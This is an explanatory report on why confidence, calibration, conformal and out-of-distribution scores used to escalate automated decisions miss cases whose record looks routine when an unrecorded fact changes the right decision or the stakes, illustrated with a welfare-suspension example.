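# Why confidence and out-of-distribution scores miss routine-looking cases with unrecorded stakes

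## How automated decisions are sent to a person for review

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use statistical models to help decide individual cases, such as whether to approve a loan, admit a patient or stop a payment. They often let the model decide the cases it handles well and send the rest to a member of staff, which is called escalation. The rule for choosing which cases to escalate matters because every other decision takes effect without anyone having looked at it.

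The usual rules for sending decisions to a person for review use the same data as the model. This is usually a sensible way to save effort, but it fails people whose file looks ordinary when something outside the file should decide their case.

### From record to decision

The model receives a record of each case's features, written x. In a welfare office, x might include a claimant's age, household type, payment history and number of missed appointments. The model uses x to compute a proposed decision and a confidence score, which estimates how likely that decision is to be correct. A second calculation may add a novelty score, which measures how far x lies from the records in the training data (much of the literature calls it an out-of-distribution, or OOD, score). If confidence falls below one threshold or novelty rises above another, the case goes to a caseworker; otherwise, the decision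 stands.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes such a system as a predictor paired with a rejector, which determines whether to accept the predictor's answer. The survey divides rejections into two types. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relationship between features and outcome, for instance because cases with similar features call for opposite decisions. Novelty rejection covers records that are too different from the training data.

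To detect ambiguous cases, designers often use the probability that the model gives to its top answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that can stop partway through an answer, credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with proposing this score for deep neural networks in 2017. To detect novel cases, a designer can measure the distance to the nearest training records, or fit a boundary around the training data and escalate whatever falls outside it. The premise is that a model misclassifies distant records more often, as *Know When to Abstain* (2025) explains in its account of distance-based methods.

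The simplest way to combine two rejectors is to send a case to a person if either one rejects it. Conformal prediction gets both rejectors from a single procedure. For a yes-or-no question, it returns the set of answers that fit the past cases well enough, at an error level the user chooses. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) accept the result only when the set holds exactly one answer. They treat a case as ambiguous if the set holds both answers and as novel if it is empty.

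The rejector may filter cases before they reach the predictor, use the predictor's output, or share a single model with it, but in each design it is a function of x. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues say that a rejector may use "any available information", but their examples are estimated probabilities, confidence levels and the object to be classified, all of which come from the record.

A confidence score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. A calibrated system correctly decides 95% of the cases it scores at 95%.

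### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on pattern recognition, published the classic optimal rule for setting the threshold in 1957. The rule is to escalate a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from a review. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) returns to the rule and relates the error rate to the rejection rate.

Write E for the cost of a wrong decision, R for the cost of a review, and p(x) for the probability, given the record, that the proposed decision is correct. Suppose a correct decision costs nothing. Deciding automatically then costs (1 − p(x)) × E on average, and the rule reads:

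escalate if (1 − p(x)) × E > R, which is the same as p(x) < 1 − R/E.

As a hypothetical example, if a review costs £30 in staff time and the office puts the harm of a wrongful suspension at £300, then R/E is 0.1, and the office should review every case in which p(x) is below 90%. If it puts the harm at £3,000, the threshold rises to 99%.

Many papers set E to 1 and write c for the cost of review. With two possible decisions, the model then answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers "no" when it is below c, and sends the case to a person when it is in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that only the side of the threshold matters, not the distance from it. With c at 0.2, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to an automatic "yes". The cost c also has to stay below 0.5, because guessing at random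 between two answers costs 0.5 on average, and a review that costs more than that would be worse than guessing.

Applying the rule requires a price for a review. An office may not have a good one, but some versions of the problem don't need it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) starts from the share of cases that reviewers have time for. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) discusses a version that sets the highest tolerable error rate among the automated decisions, then automates as many cases as that limit allows.

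Chow's rule also requires p(x) to be the true probability, but real systems estimate it from data. Hendrickx and colleagues consider the rule inappropriate in that case and prefer a threshold fitted to the model's actual true and false positive rates. The rule assigns the same R to every review, as though caseworkers were equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* as a generalisation that drops this assumption. Learning to defer trains a model to choose, from the record, between deciding a case and handing it to a person.

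These refinements improve the estimate, the costs or the model of the reviewer, but they don't change the input. The framework in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of rejection to differ between cases, but defines it as c(x), a function of the record.

### Ten thousand claimants and one missed appointment

Suppose a welfare agency has 10,000 claimants with identical records, each showing one missed appointment, and an automated system proposes suspending their benefits. Suspension is correct 97% of the time for 9,800 of them. It is never correct for the other 200, who each have a seriously ill child. The records contain no information about the health of claimants' children.

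The child's illness is unrecorded context (u), meaning facts that matter to the decision but are not in the record. The 10,000 claimants form a same-record group, a set of cases whose records are identical, or so alike that no available model can tell them apart. They all receive the same novelty score and the same confidence score, which is about 95% if calibrated. With a confidence threshold of 90%, every suspension takes effect without review, because the confidence score is above the threshold and the record is too common to be flagged as novel.

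In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors can rate such patients' risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which is computed from nine inputs. Sorting the patients by those inputs produced 669 groups with identical values, most containing only a handful of people. Exact matches therefore become scarce even with nine inputs, so in practice grouping mostly depends on the part of the definition that allows cases to be "alike enough".

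Within these groups, the researchers compared the physicians' decisions to hospitalise with what later happened to the patients. No function of the nine inputs can distinguish two patients who share all nine, so a physician who hospitalises only the sicker one must be using something else. Alur and colleagues call this side information, meaning what a human decision-maker knows about a case beyond the record. They found signs of it on average across the groups and described the evidence from this exercise as suggestive. The groups were too small and too numerous to show which patients in particular benefited from a physician's opinion.

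The problem long predates machine learning. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but he has broken his leg. The formula cannot account for the injury, and anyone who has heard about the accident would be foolish to stick with the prediction.

This is not a general argument for human judgment, because simple formulas often beat experts. Meehl's book is also an early landmark in the long line of research showing this. Alur and colleagues begin by asking why people still make most high-stakes predictions if the formulas are so good. Part of their answer is that people sometimes have information the formula lacks. In their own study, the risk scores were highly competitive with the physicians, but the physicians' judgments still contained information that the scores did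 not. An agency that sent all 10,000 suspensions to caseworkers would help some of the 200 families, perhaps most of them, but it would pay for 10,000 reviews and might introduce new errors among the other 9,800.

### What a missing fact changes

The broken leg and the sick child both change which decision is right. Other facts leave the right decision unchanged but change the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does to the person concerned.

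Suppose the chance that a suspension is wrong is 3% for each of two claimants among the 9,800. One has savings, while the other is behind with her rent and will lose her flat if a single payment fails to arrive. At the earlier figure of £300 per wrongful suspension, the expected cost of an error is £9, so a £30 review is not worthwhile. But if losing the flat raises the harm to £3,000, the expected cost for the second claimant is £90, three times the cost of a review, even though her case is no more doubtful than the first.

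With the unrecorded context written in, Chow's rule would become:

escalate if (1 − p(x, u)) × E(x, u) > R.

The child's illness lowers p, the probability that the suspension is correct, and the rent arrears raise E. The illness probably raises E too, since a family with a child in hospital would find it especially hard to go a month without income.

When a missing fact makes decisions wrong, some of the errors may surface later in appeals and corrections, where an analyst can count them. A missing fact that only raises the stakes does not change the number of errors, so counting them will not reveal it. The standard way to judge these systems is the accuracy-reject curve, which plots accuracy on the automated cases against the share of cases escalated. The curve counts each error once, whether the person affected spent an afternoon on the telephone or lost their home. An agency could therefore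 have an excellent curve without knowing that its few errors were falling on the people least able to bear them.

### Where the missing fact is

Sometimes the relevant fact is in the input but the model doesn't use it. A caseworker may have typed "child in hospital" into a notes field that the model receives but gives no weight. Or the model's form may be too simple, as when a designer fits a straight line to a curved relationship. Strictly speaking, the context in these cases is recorded, and the remedy is a better model. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more training data alone will not fix the problem when the form of the model is at fault.

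In other cases the fact is recorded elsewhere in the institution's files. For example, another department of the same agency may already be paying an allowance for the child's care, but nobody has connected that file to the suspension system. There can be good reasons for such a gap, and Madras and colleagues mention privacy and computational limits. They assume that the human decision-maker has auxiliary data that the model lacks. But in their formulas, the choice to pass a case to the human depends only on the data the model has, so the auxiliary data can help only after a case has reached a person.

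The fact may also be missing from every file. The parents have told the hospital ward and their relatives but have not thought to tell the benefits office. To learn it, someone has to ask or see for themselves, just as the physician examines a bleeding patient instead of reading the nine inputs.

A caseworker who does better than the model may know something the record lacks, make better use of what it contains, or both. Comparing cases with identical records helps to tell these explanations apart, because skill at reading the record cannot help her distinguish cases whose records are the same.

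In the literature on rejection, Hendrickx and colleagues name missing features as one reason why cases with opposite right answers can overlap. They classify this overlap as ambiguity, which a confidence score is supposed to catch. The score can catch it when the missing fact is common enough to pull the score down, but 200 families among 10,000 claimants are too few. The rest of this report deals mainly with facts that are recorded in another file or not recorded at all, because improving a model that reads the same record cannot supply either.

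## Why a confidence score does not register unrecorded context

No fix to the model or its confidence score can pick out the 200 families unless it changes the input. The model might be overconfident, or its designers might have trained it on too few cases, but the known remedies for these faults leave the input unchanged.

### Same record, same score

A confidence score s(x) depends only on the record x, so two claimants with the same record get the same score even if their unrecorded circumstances u differ, and either both go to a caseworker or neither does. This is true for any kind of model, regardless of its size or how carefully its designers trained it.

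A designer could add a random number to each score, which would send some of the group to a human reviewer. But the random number is unrelated to anyone's circumstances, so if the office drew 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants this way, it would reach about 20 of the 200 families.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) models the same situation mathematically. The outcome is a function of x and u plus noise. A human expert may see both x and u, but an algorithm has access only to x. In the paper's simplest example, the outcome is x + u plus noise, where x and u are unrelated and each averages zero. The algorithm's best prediction is then x, and more training data will not improve on it. An expert who notes only whether x and u are each positive or negative can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still contribute information about u that the algorithm lacks.

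To test whether experts use information outside x, the researchers pair cases with identical or nearly identical records, then randomly swap the experts' judgments within the pairs many times. If the experts use only the record, the swapped judgments should fit the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real judgments fit better than nearly all the swapped versions, the experts must be using something else. The researchers tried the test on emergency-room decisions about gastrointestinal bleeding, which their later study also examined, and found strong evidence that the physicians were using information beyond the risk score's nine inputs. Some of that information may have been elsewhere in the hospital's files.

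Records that are similar but not identical can get slightly different scores, as with two claimants born a day apart. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the argument to such records. It starts from a class of models, such as every neural network of a certain design, and calls a set of cases indistinguishable if, within the set, no model in the class produces outputs whose covariance with the outcome exceeds a small number α. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) This gives an exact meaning to records that are "alike enough that no available model can tell them apart". Scores can still vary within such a set, but the variation has almost nothing to do with whose decision turns out to be wrong.

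### How much the record can reveal about u

Most records carry some information about a person's unrecorded circumstances. Families with a child in hospital probably miss more appointments than other families do, so a missed appointment makes illness a little more likely. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, limits how much of this information can reach the score:

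I(score; u) ≤ I(x; u).

Here I(a; b) is the mutual information between a and b, the average amount by which learning a reduces uncertainty about b. It is zero if a and b are unrelated. A calculation on the record can keep or lose the record's information about a family, but it cannot add any.

The proof is short. There are two ways to count the information that x and the score together give about u, and they have to agree:

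I(x; u) + I(score; u | x) = I(score; u) + I(x; u | score).

The term I(score; u | x) is the information the score adds about u once x is known. It is zero because the score is computed from x alone. The term I(x; u | score) cannot be negative, so I(score; u) is at most I(x; u).

Suppose serious illness in a child is twice as common among claimants who missed an appointment as among claimants in general. A model can learn this from past cases and score the whole group slightly lower. But everyone in the group has the same x and therefore the same score, so the score can't be used to tell which families have a sick child.

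The inequality applies to anything computed from x, including the probability of the top answer, the output of a separate model trained to predict errors, and a language model's own confidence estimate, if the language model received only the record.

### Calibration averages over the missing fact

Improving the calibration does not help either. The probability that a decision is correct given the record is an average over all the circumstances that the record leaves open:

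p(correct | x) = Σ p(u | x) × p(correct | x, u), summed over the possible values of u.

For the 10,000 claimants, 98% have no sick child and a 97% chance of a correct suspension, while 2% have a sick child and no chance of one:

0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.9506.

A perfectly calibrated model gives every claimant in the group a score of 95.06%, because 9,506 of the 10,000 suspensions are correct. Families with a sick child make up 2% of the group but account for 200 of the 494 errors, or 40%. The other 294 errors fall on the remaining 9,800 claimants. An auditor who compared the scores with the outcomes would find that they agree exactly.

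The office cannot set a threshold that sends the 200 affected families to a caseworker and automates the other 9,800 suspensions. At 90%, or even 95%, it automates all 10,000. At 96% it reviews all 10,000, which costs £300,000 at £30 a review, or £1,500 for each affected family. Reviewing the whole group is still correct if the office values the harm of a wrongful suspension at £3,000, because Chow's rule then sets the threshold at 99%.

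The score does fall as the affected families become more numerous. If q is their share of the group, the group passes a 90% threshold as long as

(1 − q) × 0.97 ≥ 0.90,

which means that q can be as high as about 7.2%. The table shows what happens in a group of 10,000 for several values of q.

| Affected families | Calibrated confidence | Share of all errors that fall on them | Cases reviewed at a 90% threshold |
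|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.8% | 6% | none |
| 200 | 95.1% | 40% | none |
| 500 | 92.2% | 64% | none |
| 1,000 | 87.3% | 79% | all 10,000 |

With 500 affected families, nearly two thirds of the errors fall on 5% of the group, and the office still reviews nobody. If the missing fact made suspension wrong for only half of the affected families instead of all of them, they could make up a larger share of the group, almost 15%, before its score fell below 90%.

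A confidence score can reflect a common circumstance and miss a rare one. This is a problem because the office has probably already heard about the common ones and put them on its form.

The calculation also assumes that the office finds out which suspensions were wrong. Suppose none of the 200 families appeals and the office counts their suspensions as correct. Its data will then show 9,706 correct suspensions out of 10,000, and a model calibrated to that data will give the group a score of 97.06%.

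### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, which many confidence tools estimate separately. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the division with the questions of whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can settle the second by looking up the word. Uncertainty that comes from chance, as with the coin, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty that comes from not knowing something, as with the word, is called epistemic. Researchers usually describe epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible.

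By this summary, the 4.94% chance of error in the welfare example is aleatoric, because the model already has the right probability for the record and more cases with the same columns will not change it. Yet a phone call to the family would reveal the illness. If the office added a field for a child in hospital, the 4.94% would split into a 3% chance of error for most claimants and certain error for the 200, even though the families' circumstances had not changed.

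Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two classes of points that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate cleanly when a second is added. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both depend on the features, the possible outcomes, the class of models and the distribution of cases. They also note that a new feature reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data. An office that adds a hospital field may see only a handful of hospital cases in the first few months, which would give its model little to learn from.

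The point came up in engineering before it reached machine learning. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. On this view, even calling a coin toss aleatory is a convention. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance.

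*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more concepts than two terms can cover, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the same criticism. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, an article on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, considers a chatbot that can ask its user follow-up questions. The chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible if it has to answer now but reducible if it can ask another question. The article also reports that Mucsányi and colleagues compared estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty across twelve methods and found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates gave much the same information.

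When a software report labels some error "aleatoric" or "irreducible", the label holds only relative to the columns in the data. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, notes that in practice measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. A designer who doesn't know this may take the label as a reason to stop investigating the error.

### Ensembles, more data and a second model

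An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, for instance from different random starting points. Designers commonly treat disagreement among the models as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Bayesian methods take a similar approach, averaging the predictions of many possible models and weighting each by how plausible it is given the training data.

Every model in the ensemble or the average receives the same x. With 10,000 past cases to learn from, well-fitted models will all put the chance of a correct suspension at about 95%, give or take less than half a percentage point. Their agreement is justified because that many cases are enough to estimate the rate closely. Which families are in the other 5% remains uncertain, but this doesn't make the models disagree, because x contains nothing that would identify those families.

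Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme example of models that agree even though their training data lacks the information they need. All the training data comes from one type of input, whose outcomes are fair coin flips. The outcome for another type, absent from the training data, depends on a hidden bit. No amount of training data reveals the bit, but a single observation of the missing type would. Young trained ensembles of eight small neural networks on a slightly noisy version of this problem. As training went on, the networks converged on the same hedged answer and their measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true uncertainty due to the hidden bit stayed at 0.368. Young points out that a predictor in this position passes every calibration check and that no recalibration will remove the uncertainty.

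In Young's example, the hidden bit is the same for every input of the missing type, so one observation is enough to determine it for all of them. But in the welfare example, a child's illness is a separate fact about each family, so learning that one claimant has a sick child reveals nothing about the next claimant with the same record.

More data of the same kind would help even less. A million more records would narrow the margin around 95.06% to a few hundredths of a percentage point, but the 200 families would still receive the same score as everyone else. The office needs different data, and Young argues that a single figure for epistemic uncertainty conflates that recommendation with collecting more data.

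Some designers add a second model and escalate cases where its output differs from the first model's. This can catch mistakes peculiar to one model, such as those caused by a badly fitted curve. But if both models receive the same x, each gives the same output for every member of a same-record group, so this check escalates either all 10,000 claimants or none of them.

Agreement between models is also less reassuring than it looks. In their 2024 experiments, Alur and colleagues found that human judgment added substantial predictive value on cases where several models agreed. They connect this to algorithmic monoculture, in which models built from similar data make similar mistakes. A second model can help if it reads a different file, such as the health department's, but the improvement then comes from the file.

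### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is attractive for high-stakes decisions because it has a mathematical guarantee. In the common "split" version for numeric outcomes, a designer fits a model on part of the past data and measures its errors on the rest. To get 95% coverage, the designer finds an error size that about 95% of those held-out errors do not exceed, then draws an interval extending that far on either side of each new prediction. If the new case comes from the same population as the old ones, the interval contains the true outcome with probability at least 95%, however poor the model is.

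The guarantee is marginal, so the 95% is an average over everyone. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor who gives each patient a range for the likely fall in their blood pressure after treatment. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right for enough older patients.

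A patient would want conditional coverage, which is a 95% guarantee for people with the same record as theirs. Barber and colleagues review earlier proofs, by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no useful method can provide this guarantee without assumptions about the data. When the features vary continuously, any method that provided it would give intervals of infinite expected length for almost every record.

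Barber and colleagues then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage for every group that can be defined from the record and makes up at least some share δ of the population. They prove that this requirement also cannot be met in any useful form. A designer can meet it by running the ordinary method at a much stricter level, and no other method can do essentially better. That level is 99.5% for groups of at least 10% of the population. For groups of at least 2%, the share of claimants that the 200 families make up in the example, it would be 99.9%, and the intervals would be so wide that they might be of little use.

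The guarantee is easier to provide if the designer names the groups in advance, for example men under 25 and men from 25 to 35. The method then calibrates within each group.

The impossibility proofs do not apply to a record that many people share exactly, and the welfare office has 10,000 past cases with that record to use for calibration. Suppose it calibrates for 95% coverage of the right action, which is either "suspend" or "keep paying". The method returns only "suspend", because that is right for 95.06% of the group. The office has therefore achieved the conditional coverage that is impossible in general. Under the rule that Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use, the system may act without review when the method returns a single answer. Yet coverage is 97% for the 9,800 claimants and zero for the 200 families.

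Conditional coverage holds the recorded data x fixed but still averages over the unrecorded context u. Naming groups in advance would help only if the office could identify families with a child in hospital, and it has no field recording that.

### When the record contains a proxy

This example is arguably unrealistic, because real records have dozens or hundreds of fields, and 10,000 claimants will seldom match on all of them. A family with a child in hospital may leave traces, such as a claim for hospital travel, a change in childcare payments or a string of calls to the helpline. Each of these is a proxy, a recorded fact that tends to accompany the unrecorded one. The score can use whatever information the proxies contain without violating the data processing inequality, and a flexible model is good at finding such patterns.

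This is a good objection, and sometimes it succeeds. Suppose the record shows claims for hospital travel, and that 60% of the affected families have made one, compared with 1% of the other claimants. Of the 10,000 claimants, 218 then have a travel claim, and 120 of those have a seriously ill child. A calibrated model scores the suspensions of these 218 at about 44%, and they all go to a caseworker. The office reaches 120 of the 200 affected families with 218 reviews, which is far better than reviewing all 10,000 claimants.

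The other 80 families are now slightly worse off. They are among the 9,782 claimants with no travel claim, whose score rises from 95.1% to 96.2%. They may not have claimed for travel because the hospital is within walking distance, or because nobody told the parents that they could. An office that sees the proxy working may also be less inclined to look for the families it misses.

A weaker proxy may not change any decisions. Suppose that 30% of the affected families have telephoned the helpline in the past week, compared with 10% of the others. A call is evidence of illness, which is nearly three times as common among callers as in the whole group. But only 60 of the 1,040 callers have a sick child, so the calibrated score for callers is 91.4%, and all of them pass the 90% threshold.

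In this example, a proxy has to be about 3.8 times as common among the affected families as among the others before the score for claimants who have it falls below 90%. The rarer the circumstance, the higher this ratio has to be. If only 20 families were affected instead of 200, the proxy would have to be about 39 times as common among them. The model would also have to learn the pattern from perhaps a dozen past cases, assuming that anyone had recorded those suspensions as mistakes. Proxies therefore lower the score most easily for common circumstances, which already lower it somewhat on their own.

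Records can also arrive too late. If a child goes into hospital on Monday and the system suspends the payment on Tuesday, there may not yet be a travel claim or a change in childcare payments for the model to use.

The objection is more promising when it proposes richer inputs. A caseworker's note or a phone call transcript may contain the deciding fact. Alur and colleagues give the example of a physician's free-text notes, which can hold information missing from the structured health record. They prove that predictions from such notes can be more accurate than any model using the structured record, within a set of cases that those models cannot tell apart. If a parent has told the agency about the illness and someone has typed it in, a model that reads the text may well lower its confidence. But if nobody has asked and the parent has not mentioned it, a larger text model has no more information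 about the illness than a small one.

A study on detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, from chest X-rays suggests that even very detailed inputs leave room for human judgment. The researchers could identify in advance a subset of patients, nearly 30% of the total, for whom human judgment could improve the algorithms' predictions. Their method cannot distinguish experts who have extra information from experts who interpret the same image better, so the result does not prove that the images lacked something. But it counts against assuming that an input with thousands of numbers must contain everything relevant.

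Even a perfect proxy would not help with a fact that only raises the stakes, such as the rent arrears. If the agency added a claimant's arrears to the record, her confidence score would not change, because it estimates only how likely the decision is to be correct. The new field would affect escalation only if the escalation rule also took account of the harm a wrong decision would cause.

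## Why a novelty score treats these cases as typical

A novelty score misses the 200 families, just as a confidence score does, because it measures how unusual a family's record is, and theirs is one of the most common the agency has. Having a child in hospital is unusual, but their record doesn't show it.

### Four novelty scores

A neural network that classifies records first turns a record x into a list of numbers z(x), called features. From the features it computes a number f_i(x), called a logit, for each possible answer i. Many novelty scores use either the logits or the features.

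Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested one of the simplest, the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them:

max_i exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

The probability a classifier gives its predicted class can serve as a novelty score, with a low value suggesting a novel input. For the many systems that already use this probability as their confidence score, using it again to measure novelty adds nothing. The probability can also be high for meaningless inputs. A network trained on handwritten digits gave its predicted class an average probability of 91% when shown random noise.

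Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different function of the logits:

energy(x) = −T × log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T).

T is a constant, often set to 1. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. The softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, while the energy also depends on their overall size. Liu and colleagues compare two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The maximum softmax probabilities were almost the same, at 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

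A third score uses the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and a matrix Σ describing how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

min_c (z(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z(x) − μ_c).

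Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives a difference less weight in a feature that normally varies a lot. With two refinements, the method detected 96% of images of house numbers at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 32% for the maximum softmax probability.

The fourth approach uses a generative model, which learns how common different inputs are and assigns each input x a density d(x). If many people share exactly the same record, d(x) is that record's share of all records. A case is escalated when d(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this rule can fail badly with images. Several kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs they were trained on. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative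 Models Using Typicality* (2019), much the same team responded with a method that compares −log d(x) with its usual value and flags differences in either direction.

### The scores of the 10,000 claimants

Suppose the training data contains 100,000 past records, and 10,000 of them are identical to the record in the welfare example. As before, 200 of the 10,000 come from families with a seriously ill child. The density of the record is

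d(x) = 0.098 + 0.002 = 0.10,

where 0.098 is the contribution of the claimants without a seriously ill child and 0.002 that of the affected families. A score that had access to the illness could flag the combination of this record and a sick child, which is 49 times rarer than the same record without one. But the generative model has only the record, so it gives each of the 200 families a density of 0.10.

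The other three scores are also the same for the whole group, and that value has to count as typical under any formula. Designers often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary cases pass. Flagging this record would mean flagging at least 10% of ordinary cases, so any threshold that passes 95% of them has to pass all 10,000 cases in the group.

The designer could make the threshold strict enough to escalate the group, but the density rule would then also escalate every less common record, which could be nearly all the agency's cases.

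### The oracle test

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better formulas cannot fix novelty detection. Feature-based scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the model is about which known answer to give. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

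A model can be unsure which object to name in a photograph from its training distribution that contains several, yet label an unfamiliar image confidently. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on three collections of unfamiliar images. A threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar ones, on average.

An input's density in the training data isn't enough to determine the probability that it came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio of the input's density under the other distribution to its density in the training data. A generative model of the training data provides only the second density.

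To find out how much a better score could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. An ordinary detector learns only from familiar inputs. The researchers then tested the oracle on new images from the same two sources.

The paper reports its results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper treats the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as error that no method using those features can remove, though the oracle is a linear classifier and a more flexible one might do somewhat better. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, this error was more than 5% even for the largest model tested, which was trained on internet-scale data.

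In a smaller demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network was 95% accurate on the three classes it knew, but the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from those classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, so the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats.

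### Discarded information and missing information

Both the dogs and the 200 families produce features that the model cannot distinguish from those of ordinary cases. But the photographs showed that the animals were dogs, and the network discarded that information because its task did not require it. A network trained on more kinds of animal could keep it.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, study this kind of loss in networks trained on a single type of image, such as medical scans. They prove that, under idealised conditions, such a network discards every feature that identifies the type of image, because these features do not help it tell one class from another. The researchers could recover the information by using a second network, pretrained on a much wider range of images. At a threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images, distances in the second network's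 features missed only 0.9% of images from outside the domain. A network fine-tuned on the single domain missed 38.9% with a conventional score. (The pretrained network was much worse at spotting new classes within the domain, missing 79.7% of them.)

No second network can do this for the 200 families, because the claimants' records are all identical. Even an oracle trained on the whole record instead of the model's features, with labels showing which past claimants had a seriously ill child, would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. For cats and dogs, an oracle trained on the full photographs would do well.

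Estimating the right quantity, as Li and colleagues recommend, would not help either, because even a perfect estimate of the chance that a claimant has a seriously ill child would be 2% for all 10,000 claimants. Yang and colleagues define the task to cover only labels that depend solely on the input x, which excludes such cases.

A designer can use the same idea as a diagnostic. If appeals have identified some affected cases, an analyst can train two classifiers to separate them from other cases, one on the model's features and one on the full record. If only the second works, the model is discarding useful information and a better detector may help. If neither does much better than chance, the agency probably needs information that is not in the record. These results are tentative when the sample is small, especially since families who appeal may differ from those who don't.

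### Rare, novel and unrecorded

"Unusual" can mean several things. A rare case, such as a 90-year-old claimant with a dependent child, has a record that resembles few past ones. A novel case comes from a source that the training data did not cover, such as a region that joined the scheme last month. Li and colleagues make the same distinction when they note that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the training distribution rather than from outside it. Unrecorded context differs from both, because it can be common or rare, old or new.

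| Case | Rare record? | New since training? | Deciding fact in the record? | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-year-old with a dependent child | yes | no | yes | high |
| Claimant from a newly added region, with unfamiliar entries | yes | yes | yes | high |
| One missed appointment, child in hospital | no | no | no | low |
| One missed appointment, child with a newly discovered disease | no | yes | no | low |

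The affected families may not be novel. Parents of sick children have presumably missed appointments for as long as the agency has scheduled them, so the training data already contains such families. Unless they appealed, the data probably records their suspensions as correct and has no label that distinguishes them.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows by accident what happens when a supposedly unfamiliar group is already in the training data. He tested a novelty detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, meaning the detector ranked memos as more typical than the familiar documents. The network had trained on memos, and they were also in the data that defined what was typical. When he removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

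The welfare agency cannot make the same correction because it doesn't know which past cases to delete. Even if it did, deleting the 200 families' records would leave 9,800 identical ones and lower the density of that record from 10% to 9.8%.

### What novelty scores catch

A novelty score is still useful for problems that change the record. A faulty import might put postcodes in the income field, or a new form might use codes the model has never received. The first claimants from a new scheme may have combinations of age, income and household type absent from the training data. In each case the model's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the new records, and escalation gives a person the chance to notice the problem.

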